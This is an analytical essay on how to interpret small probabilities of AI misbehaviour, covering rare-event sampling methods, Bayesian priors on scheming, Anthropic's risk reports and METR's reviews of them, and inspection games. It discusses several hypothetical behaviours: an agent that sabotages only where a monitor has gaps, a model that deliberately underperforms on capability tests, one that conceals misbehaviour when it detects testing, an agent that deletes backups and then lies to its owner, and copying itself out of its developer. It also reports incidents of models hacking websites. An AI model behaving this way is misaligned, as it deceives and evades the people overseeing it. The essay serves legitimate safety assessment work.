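Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered. They pause many runs partway through their outputs, sort them into groups, and give more continuations to the groups that seem more likely to fail. Suppose 100 runs of the toy agent have each written one token, and each run stands for 1 per cent of the probability. Ninety have written "copy" and ten have written "delete" or "overwrite". The method drops some of the first group and duplicates members of the second until there are 50 of each. Each "copy" run now stands for 1.8 per cent and each of the others for 0.2 per cent, so the group totals are still 90 and 10 per cent. The estimate is right on average however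 the tester forms the groups, but bad groups make it noisier.

In one test, a small model trained on children's stories continued a story about a girl who finds a cabinet, and a toxic continuation counted as a failure. About a million ordinary runs gave a failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues repeated their method 40 times with 14,336 runs each, and one good version of it averaged 1.25 in 100,000. The spread between repeats was about 2.1 in 100,000, larger than the rate, and this version was only about twice as efficient as counting failures in ordinary runs.

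*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics to estimate how often another small children's-story model, given one fixed prompt, writes text that is very hard to read. The researchers' program cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours difficult text. A correction recovers the original probabilities. The method covered ranges of difficulty in which none of 4.2 million ordinary stories fell. However, the estimates for the rarest cases could still change substantially with longer runs, and the researchers trust them only to the right order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found none of those rarer than about one in 100,000.

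Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), extrapolate a model's compliance rate from versions of it that comply more often. They blend the scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse. As the blend moves towards the original, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line. For example, if blends that are 60, 70 and 80 per cent original comply 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent of the time, the line predicts a rate of one in 100,000 for the original. The method used up to 30 times fewer runs than counting and was as good at separating requests that the model answers at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answers. This tests how well the method sorts requests more than how accurately it predicts rates. The straight line is only an observed pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri say that it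 may not hold in other settings.

### From tested queries to deployment

Jones and colleagues combine both kinds of randomness. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which comes from sampling, and use the spread of these probabilities across queries to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

The forecast relies on a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. A behavior that looks negligibly rare in a small test can therefore become almost certain to occur in deployment. Jones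 and colleagues transform the probabilities so that the pattern becomes linear, then fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

For the misuse tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote batches of 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful answer or keyword, because that takes less computation than judging many full replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also forecast power-seeking actions, the events in these studies that come closest to a deliberate choice.

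Such a forecast can extend only the pattern in the test queries. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 follow-up, finds that the method tends to predict too many failures, but can predict too few when deployment includes a rare type of query that has a high failure rate and is missing from the test set. Model B is an extreme case, since almost certainly none of 900 queries would mention a replacement.

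| Study | What varies | Models | Rates studied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | One to four layers | 10^−9 to 10^−5 | Importance sampling beats counting with 65,536 runs |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | One to four layers | 10^−9 to 10^−5 | Best method depends on the cost of underestimates |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | Five safety-trained chat models | About 10^−4 (checked by counting) | 10 to 20 times fewer runs than counting |
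| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Down to 10^−9 | Over 800 times as efficient below 10^−7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Outputs | A story model, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 10^−5 to 10^−2 | About twice as efficient in the story test |
| Dorman and colleagues | Outputs | A story model | Beyond the reach of 4.2 million runs | Right order of magnitude, not independently checked |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Outputs | Qwen 3 4B | Down to 10^−5 | Sorts requests with up to 30 times fewer runs |
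| Jones and colleagues | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models | From 900 to 90,000 queries | Within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of misuse forecasts |

The lowest rates that have been independently checked are for single tokens from small models. For harmful answers from chat models, the lowest checked rate is around one in 10,000, a hundred times more frequent than one in a million. Wu and Hilton say that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the world, as when a model forms a plan and carries it out. These gaps in the measurements don't undermine the argument from computation, which is only that there is a rate to measure.

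### An event and a distribution

The view needs an event that a program can recognise, but the program can be a language model, which widens the range of events. ARC suggests defining "writes buggy code" as whatever makes GPT-4 answer YES when someone shows it the code and asks about bugs. The rate then depends on the judge as well as the model. In another of the story tests, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for failure from a toxicity score of 5 to 3, and the rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000 with no change to the model. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that its judge fails to notice.

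A rate of deletions still includes both slips and deliberate choices. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton suggest defining the catastrophe so strictly that the model could not cause it by accident. For the file-keeping agent, the event might be deleting the backups, altering the log to hide the deletion, and then telling the owner that the files are safe, a sequence that few slips would produce.

The view also requires an explicit input distribution, which can be a formula, the output of another language model, or a collection of records. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses 4,961 recorded coding sessions, each equally likely. The researchers repeatedly drew 3,000 sessions at random and computed an upper bound on the chance that the next session would show a type of failure not yet seen. Because they knew the whole population, they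 could compare each bound with the exact probability.

Kaur objects to calling a harm rate a property of the model, since it also depends on how testers elicit the harm, how they score it, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. A defender of the view can accept this. A car's fuel consumption also depends on the route, the load and the driver, but engineers specify a test cycle, and the litres per 100 kilometres on that cycle are a fact about the car. In the same way, "this policy fails on 0.7 in a million inputs drawn from D, according to detector C" is either true or false, whatever anyone believes. Another developer could publish a different rate for the same weights using a different D, and both rates could be correct. The rate does not measure how closely D resembles the inputs that the policy will receive.

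ARC hopes the choice of D will matter less if D is "wide enough" to give some probability to every input that could arise in deployment. At temperature zero, the failure rate is the total probability of the inputs that cause failure. If every possible input had a probability of at least m and the failure rate were below m, no input could cause a failure, even one that lets the policy tell it is no longer being tested. But m would be extremely small. If D chose 1,000 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, m would be about 10^−4701, whereas the rarest events in the studies above have probabilities around 10^−9.

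A tester who suspects a particular trigger can do much better. If one input in a thousand carries a 2032 date, 3,000 clean runs rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a policy that always misbehaves in 2032. Sampling offers no such shortcut for triggers nobody has thought of, which is one reason Hilton is more hopeful about methods that examine the model's internals.

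## The view that the number states how sure the assessors are

On a second view, the probability is a degree of belief that measures how confident the assessors are, given their evidence, that the agent will not do what they fear. However many clean runs a tester collects, the policy might still have a trigger that nobody has thought of, and anyone deciding whether to release it has to judge how likely that is. On this view, that judgement is most of what "below one in a million" means, so the most important term in the formula for P(failure) is b(d), which the rate view leaves out.

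### A fact that nobody has looked up

Someone who has never looked up the billionth decimal digit of π should assign a probability of one in ten to its being a 7, and someone who has looked it up should assign 0 or 1. The digit is the same for both, so the one in ten can only describe the first person's ignorance.

The belief view treats a trained model in the same way. Training has fixed the weights, and the weights determine what the file-keeping agent would do if it read that the company was about to replace it. The agent has either learned to retaliate or it hasn't, so someone who says there is a 5 per cent chance that it has is describing the evidence.

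Assessors have no useful frequency to report instead of their confidence. The developer trains one model with these weights, and that model has the disposition in every run or in none. Assessors could count how many models trained the same way have the disposition, but developers train few frontier models, and never two in quite the same way.

A regulator deciding whether to approve a release also needs a number that reflects all the uncertainty, including uncertainty about the AI's disposition. Even three million clean runs cannot supply that number without some view of how plausible a dangerous policy was beforehand. So people who report only rates still need a degree of belief before they can act on those rates.

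Choosing the belief view over the rate view makes little difference when the rate is known, because under Lewis's Principal Principle the assessors' confidence in a failure should then equal the rate. The two views differ when the rate is unknown. If a developer says one in a million and an auditor says one in a thousand, at least one of them is wrong about the agent on the rate view, whereas both could be reasonable on the belief view. On the belief view, they should argue about the evidence they don't share.

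### Programs that may be perfect

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. A program doesn't wear out, and if it fails on an input today it will fail on the same input tomorrow, so it isn't obvious why its reliability should involve probability. Bev Littlewood, who built some of the early statistical models of software reliability, traced the uncertainty to two sources. One is the environment, because even someone with a complete list of the faults would not know when an input that triggers one will arrive. The other is repair, because engineers who fix a fault do not know how often it would have caused failures, or whether the fix has introduced another. In the formula for P(failure), the environment corresponds to q(x) and the doubt about repairs to b(d). Retraining a model to remove an unwanted behavior is a repair in this sense.

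Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to use such a belief in an engineering calculation. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state, such as two separate circuits that can each shut down a reactor. Channel A is an ordinary complex program that presumably contains faults, so engineers can claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that they can plausibly claim it is perfect, meaning it will never fail. Because B's perfection is already a matter of fact, even if the engineers don't know the answer, a probability that B is not perfect measures their doubt.

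Engineers cannot get the failure rate of the whole system by multiplying the rates of the two channels. A situation that is hard for one program is often hard for the other, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe it as well known that nobody can assume independence here. But B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

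P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is perfect does not depend on the situation. Learning that A failed in some situation therefore gives an engineer no information about whether B contains a fault. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and the engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that B is perfect, the chance that the system fails on a demand is at most one in a million. The first figure is a failure rate, while the second is how sure the engineers are.

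A claim that a program is perfect also applies however long the program runs. In another paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, Zhao and colleagues mention the chance that a single system will never fail during its lifetime. A program that fails once in a million runs will almost certainly fail at least once in a billion. If engineers are 99 per cent sure that a program is perfect, they can be at least 99 per cent sure that it will complete a billion runs without failing.

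A language model sampled at a temperature above zero is never perfect in this sense, because the softmax gives every output some probability. It is closer to what Zhao and colleagues call a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure rate is too small to matter in practice.

The bound can also fail if one of the channels is an agent with goals. Suppose channel A is an AI agent, channel B is a monitor that blocks sabotage, and the assessors think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor has a gap. The agent looks for gaps and attempts sabotage only if it finds one, in which case it does so on half its tasks. Averaged over the assessors' beliefs, the agent attempts sabotage on one task in 2,000. Multiplying that by the one-in-1,000 chance of a gap gives one in two million, but the chance of unblocked sabotage on a task could be as high as one in 2,000, because every attempt happens when the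 monitor has a gap.

### What clean tests can add

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a degree of belief, shows how far testing can move the assessors. Let D be the claim that the model has a hidden harmful disposition, let P(D) be their confidence in it before testing (the prior), and let s be the share of tests in which the disposition would show. If a model without the disposition passes every test, then after n clean tests

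P(D | n clean) = P(D) (1 − s)^n / [P(D) (1 − s)^n + 1 − P(D)]

Take a prior of 1 per cent and 1,000 clean tests. The result (the posterior) depends almost entirely on s:

| Tests in which the disposition would show | Chance of 1,000 clean tests if the model has it | Confidence afterwards that it has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.00004 | 4 in 10 million |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.905 | 0.9 per cent |
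| None | 1 | 1 per cent |

The test record is the same in all three rows, but the tests reduce a serious worry to less than one in a million in the top row and have no effect in the bottom row.

With s at 1 per cent, 918 clean tests are enough to bring the assessors' probability that the model is dangerous below one in a million, and with s at 0.01 per cent it takes about 92,000. Both are far fewer than three million, partly because the assessors began 99 per cent sure that the model was harmless, and partly because they assumed that a dangerous model would reveal itself at a known rate. An auditor who began at 50 per cent would need 1,375 tests instead of 918. So people who disagree about the prior can reach agreement with fairly few extra tests, as long as they agree about s. If the auditor believes that the disposition would never show in a test, no number of tests will make the auditor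 agree with the assessors.

Real assessors do not know s. Suppose they divide their 1 per cent equally among the three rows. After 1,000 clean tests, their total confidence that the model has a hidden disposition is 0.64 per cent, slightly more than half of it in the disposition that never shows. After a million clean tests, the total is 0.34 per cent, practically all of it in that disposition, because clean tests are evidence only against dispositions that tests can find. For the total to fall below one in a million, they would have to be that sure, before running any tests, that the model had no disposition that could stay hidden in all of them.

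A disposition could stay hidden if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about s, the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests, given that the model might recognise them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that evaluation awareness weakens the tests much more if the model is in fact dangerously misaligned. The formula supports this, since s is the rate at which a model that has the disposition would reveal it. How often harmless models notice that they are in a test does not directly affect s.

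### Where the prior comes from

A prior on a hidden disposition has to come from arguments about what training tends to produce. The best-known figure comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report *Scheming AIs* put the probability that advanced AIs that do well in training would be doing so in order to gain power later at about 25 per cent. Carlsmith described the figure as subjective and made it conditional on developers using ordinary machine-learning methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

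Carlsmith gave reasons for both a higher and a lower estimate. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power, then a very wide range of goals would lead a model to perform well, and training could produce any of them. But scheming might not be a good strategy for gaining power, and the extra reasoning it requires could reduce a model's performance, so training might select against it. No experiment shows how to weigh these considerations. The estimate also predates every model now in use, so it shows how people formed such priors but is weak evidence about any current system.

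The size of such a prior affects what tests can achieve. Someone who started at 25 per cent and saw 1,000 clean tests would end up at about one in 70,000 if the disposition would show in 1 per cent of tests, but would stay at 25 per cent if it would never show in them.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues took up the same problem in *Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Its top-level claim here is the probabilistic claim that the system is unlikely to cause catastrophic outcomes by scheming. They say a developer could support this claim by arguing that the system is incapable of scheming, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that controls around it would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if it tried. Evidence that the system shares its developers' aims could strengthen these arguments.

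In the worked example, an argument that the model can't scheme removes the bottom row of the table, because a model that can't hide its disposition must show it at some rate. The other two arguments don't change the probability of the disposition but reduce its consequences. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that developers had not yet confidently met many of the assumptions these arguments need.

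### Anthropic's risk grades

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a much fuller attempt to state such a probability for particular models. It covers the company's models up to 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. Anthropic defines misalignment as a hidden property of a single computation a model carries out in a particular situation. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains its models on. Nobody needs to be able to observe the misalignment, so scheming while calculating a single token counts even if the model's text looks harmless.

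On this definition, whether a computation is misaligned is a fact about the computation, but the computation may not be "fully understood" without tools for examining a model's internals that do not exist yet. The definition therefore suits the belief view, because a probability that the model is misaligned then measures how far the available evidence falls short of settling a fact that nobody can inspect.

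Misalignment is pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. This is close to the difference between the top row and the lower rows of the table above. Misalignment is also known if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists, and unknown otherwise. Whether it is known depends on the assessors' evidence, so a misaligned computation can go from unknown to known when someone reads a log, without any change to the weights.

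Mowshowitz doubts that the first distinction is natural, since the narrow context could be any situation that the model confidently classifies as not a test. This is the worst case for a tester, because a model that misbehaves in that context could misbehave on most real tasks and on no tests.

Anthropic then writes the risk as a sum of three terms, for known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. "Severe" means that it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or corrupting the training data of its successors. Each term is a product:

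risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Anthropic fills in the product with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Claim about occurrence or harm | Claim about mitigation of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

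The same formula uses different kinds of probability in different rows. Known misalignment has already occurred, so its first factor is close to 1, and Anthropic could in principle estimate the other factors by counting incidents and how many of them its monitors stopped. For unknown misalignment, the first factor can only be a degree of belief, because by definition the assessors have no particular reason to think such misalignment exists.

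The case for "very unlikely" also has the structure of Bayes' rule. Three of its four supporting claims concern what to expect before testing: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be bad, and the new models' training. The fourth is the test result, the alignment assessment. Anthropic's earlier *Risk Report*, from February 2026, made this structure more explicit, with one claim headed "Prior expectations" and the next "Alignment assessment".

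These supports are not independent. Anthropic's opening claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight, and it accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose each of the four supports would cut the odds of pervasive misalignment by a factor of five. If they were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 625. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to make all four look just as good, together they can cut the odds by at most a factor of 50.

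The evidence for the opening claim is that the models do badly on tests of hidden reasoning and disguised action. But a model that was good at hiding might do badly on those tests on purpose. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, and says in the heading that models might have stronger covert capabilities "than we believe".

The claim that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated assumes that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would have to make many attempts, and that the monitors would catch at least one. If the monitors had an independent 0.3 probability of catching each attempt, the probability that 20 attempts would all escape would be less than 1 in 1,000. Mowshowitz worries that the misses follow a pattern, in which case a model could make all its attempts where the monitors are weak. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic once gave models unintended internet access 141,006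 times in an evaluation, including three incidents in which the models hacked real websites, and noticed only in a later review.

### From "very low" to "low"

The overall risk grade has risen slowly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic assessed a model called Mythos Preview and called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August grade was "low", and most of the press coverage led with that change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic maintained that its claims still pointed to "very low", but chose "low" out of caution "due to increased uncertainty", and also cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

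If the grade described a failure rate, greater uncertainty alone would be an odd reason to raise it. A surveyor who becomes less sure of a hill's height reports a wider margin of error, not a greater height. But assessors who become less sure of their reasoning usually should raise their degree of belief in something improbable. With the earlier prior of 1 per cent and 1,000 clean tests, assessors who are certain that the disposition would show in 1 per cent of tests end up at 4 in 10 million. If an embarrassing incident makes them 10 per cent confident that it would never show in tests, they end up at about one in 1,000. Their figure has risen more than 2,000-fold, although the model is the same and has passed every test.

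The grade makes most sense as a statement of confidence, weighted by how bad the outcome would be. A defender of the rate view could reply that "low" is the top of a margin of error, which also rises when knowledge gets worse. The incidents were also new evidence about how the models behave, so some of the change could be an ordinary correction to an estimated rate. But the top of a margin of error still describes what the assessors know, and unlike a confidence bound from clean runs, this one moved because Anthropic trusted its own argument less.

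The statement is vague, however. Mowshowitz objects that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and considers the risk at least "low", leaning towards "medium". The words for the probabilities being multiplied are just as vague. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated means 60 per cent, the chance of unmitigated harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is 0.8 per cent. If they mean 0.01 per cent and 80 per cent, it is 0.002 per cent, which is 400 times smaller.

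METR's October review of the misalignment section disputed the method but agreed that the risk is low (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). These positions are consistent, because two parties can hold similar degrees of belief for different reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A review on that basis can catch errors of reasoning in the report, but it adds little independent evidence about the models. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

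METR had extensive non-public data for its November review of a different section, on AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. METR could disagree with Anthropic about the threshold because a claim about a doubling can be wrong, whereas almost any small number counts as "low".

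### Can anyone score such a belief?

The main objection to the belief view is that the assessors' numbers are hard to check. We can trust a weather service if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which it gave a 30 per cent chance. But a model either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, so each model gives only one result. If nothing happens, that result fits an estimate of one in a million almost as well as an estimate of one in a thousand. Each model that causes no catastrophe favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.001, so it would take about 3,000 such models to favour it by 20 to 1, and by then the worry would be out of date.

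Part of the reply is that some beliefs can be shown to be wrong without observing any outcome. For example, the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic graded the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers into a model as "low", and Mowshowitz observes that this alone keeps the overall grade from being "very low", whatever the other claims show. De Finetti's betting argument rests on the same requirement that beliefs be consistent. But consistency is a weak test, because someone could be perfectly consistent and still far too optimistic.

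A better reply is to break the belief into parts and score the ones that repeat, such as the value of s. Developers can train some models to have hidden harmful dispositions, give testers a set of models without telling them which are bad, and count how many of the bad ones they catch. If the testers catch 45 out of 50, the assessors have a measured detection rate instead of a guess. They still have to judge whether dispositions that arise naturally are as easy to find as planted ones, and that judgement is harder to score. Assessors can also build a record on common events. Everyone could see that OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 20, and that is a reason to trust similar forecasts somewhat less.

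Zhao and colleagues also draw support from the operating experience of similar earlier systems. A simple version uses a rule that goes back to Laplace. If k earlier systems have all been free of a fault, and the assessors began with no opinion about how common the fault is, their confidence that the next system has it should be 1/(k + 2). After 20 fault-free predecessors this is 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. Anthropic's appeal to experience with earlier Claude models is an argument of this kind. It works only if the new models resemble the old ones and somebody would have noticed a fault in the old ones. A track record alone would justify a figure of one in a million only after nearly a million fault-free predecessors.

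## The view that a strategic choice has no single rate

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can estimate the chance of rain from how often it has rained in similar conditions, because the decision has no effect on the rain. A driver deciding whether to speed can't estimate the chance of a police check this way, because the police choose when to patrol partly based on how they expect people to drive. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasts these two decisions and calls the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

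A third view of the one-in-a-million figure is that it cannot be a fixed rate if the agent chooses strategically. If an agent sabotages tasks only when it expects to get away with it, its chance of sabotage depends on the safeguards around it. A developer who uses a measurement of that chance to decide how many safeguards to buy cannot expect the chance to stay the same afterwards. A car's fuel consumption, by contrast, does not depend on whether the tester is watching. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls the likelihood of an opponent's move "endogenous", meaning that it results from the players' reasoning about one another.

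### The dispute over terrorism risk

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks with event trees, a method engineers use for reactor accidents. An event tree splits a disaster into steps and gives each step a probability. Some steps in the department's tree were decisions by terrorists. In 2008 the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* objected that the tree treated these decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. The council wanted attack probabilities to be calculated from a model of an opponent who observes the defences and then picks the most damaging option left.

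*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) made a similar case against a formula that US agencies used to set priorities. "Threat" is the probability of an attack, "vulnerability" is the probability that it succeeds, and "consequence" is the loss if it does. Cox argued that the analyst should predict the attacker's best response to each defence instead of assigning a probability of attack directly.

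Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, proved that a defender facing chance should concentrate resources where they have the most effect, while a defender facing an opponent should spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites. Suppose a defender has ten hours of guarding to divide between two sites, and a strike on either site would cause a loss of 100 units if it were unguarded. Each hour of guarding cuts the loss by 3 at the first site and by 2 at the second. If the strike is random and equally likely to hit either site, the best plan puts all ten hours into the first, for an average loss of 85. An opponent would then hit the second site and cause the full loss of 100. Against an opponent, the defender does better with four hours at the first site and six at the second, which limits the loss to 88 at either site.

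Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of attack probabilities. They held that an attack probability is an analyst's degree of belief, given the present defences and what analysts know of the terrorists' aims and abilities, and that analysts reassess it when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and a judgement about a flood or a machine. They also pointed out that officials who refuse to give numbers still have to use words. A 1951 US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but the people who wrote it turned out to have meant odds ranging from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against.

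Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with examples in which the estimate changes what happens. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker reads the ranking. An attacker who avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, will always choose the middle one, so any ranking will be wrong. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, the ranking will always be right, even if the experts made it at random.

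They then drop the assumption that the attacker sees the analysis. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B 60 per cent. A success kills a million people, or 100,000 if the defender has guarded that target heavily, or 200,000 if the defender has guarded both lightly. A simple analysis says that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should guard B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work. Brown and Cox give the probabilities for three cases, and the expected deaths follow from their figures:

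| What the attacker can find out first | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths if B is heavily guarded | Expected deaths if both are lightly guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker prefers A if both would work and gives up if neither would. A defender who doesn't know which row applies has a set of probabilities. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means guarding both targets.

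Past frequencies can also mislead a defender. In another of their examples, type A attacks have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B attacks 11 per cent, so A looks like the weak point. But elite attackers made nearly all the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the B attacks, and within each group B succeeds about twice as often. If the defender strengthens A and both groups switch to B, more attacks will succeed.

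I think Ezell and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that attack probabilities change, since they never said the probabilities were constant. The table doesn't rule out degrees of belief either. An analyst who thought the three rows equally likely would put the chance of attack A at about 0.23, and would also guard both targets. A harder objection is that analysts cannot condition on knowledge that only the attacker has, as Brown and Cox (2011) insist in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to a letter from Ezell. An analyst's probability can be reasonable given the analyst's evidence and still be a poor prediction of what a better-informed attacker will do.

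### An inspection game

Game theorists study the same problem with a simpler model, the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another whether to check. Let the first player be an agent that could sabotage a task and the second an auditor who checks a share *a* of tasks. The agent gains 1 from sabotage that nobody audits and loses 9 from sabotage that the auditor catches. Honest work earns it 0. Its expected gain from sabotage is

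(1 − a) × 1 − a × 9 = 1 − 10a

The agent's expected gain from sabotage is positive when the auditor checks fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and negative when the auditor checks more. An agent that maximises its gain will therefore sabotage every task at an audit rate of 9 per cent and none at 11 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, both options give it the same expected gain. Its sabotage rate is therefore 1 or 0 depending on the audit rate, and the average of the two would be wrong at both 9 and 11 per cent. This jump doesn't depend on any view about free will, since a ten-line program with the same rule would show it.

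Suppose the auditor loses 1 for each audit and gains 50 for each act of sabotage it catches. If it checks everything, the agent never sabotages, the audits catch nothing, and the auditor would do better to stop. Once the audits stop, sabotage becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both players to randomise. The auditor has to check 10 per cent of tasks, because otherwise the agent would have a clear best choice. The agent has to sabotage 2 per cent of tasks, because otherwise the auditor would have a clear best choice. At that rate, the expected gain from an audit (50 × 0.02) equals the loss of 1. A pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing alone is a Nash equilibrium, and a strategy that randomises between actions is a mixed strategy.

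*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) emphasises that each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. If the penalty for the agent rises from 9 to 19, its expected gain becomes 1 − 20a and the equilibrium audit rate falls to 5 per cent, but the sabotage rate stays at 2 per cent. Halving the cost of an audit cuts the sabotage rate to 1 per cent, even though the agent's payoffs don't change. Tsebelis similarly concluded that, in equilibrium, a heavier penalty for crime changes how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it.

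People don't follow the theory this closely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the penalty more than the equilibrium predicts. Political scientists have also objected to the model. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco argues that the game should be a repeated one, as it is for most police forces, which face the same local burglars again and again.

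The result changes again if the auditor moves first. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it. An auditor who credibly promised to check 11 per cent of tasks would face no sabotage, while one who checked 10 per cent without a promise would face a sabotage rate of 2 per cent. Almost all of the difference comes from what the agent believes about the auditor.

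### What it means to attack 2 per cent of the time

Game theorists disagree about what the equilibrium figure of 2 per cent refers to, though it looks like what a regulator would want, the probability of a deliberate choice.

On the oldest interpretation of a mixed strategy, the player actually randomises, as if by rolling a die. This seems odd for a person, because in equilibrium sabotage and honest work have the same expected payoff, so the person has no reason to get the odds right. It seems less odd for a language model, whose decoder draws tokens at random. But models have been bad at using that randomness to play mixed strategies. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models could work out the right mixed strategy for a game and then fail to play it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other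 wins if they differ, and found that opponents could exploit several of them. It also cites work in which models came to play the same side nearly every time.

In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger interpreted a player's mixed strategy as the other players' beliefs about what that player will do. On this view, the agent may already have decided whether to sabotage the task, and the 2 per cent is the auditor's confidence that it will. An auditor with that confidence would have no reason to prefer auditing to not auditing. The equilibrium is a set of mutually consistent beliefs.

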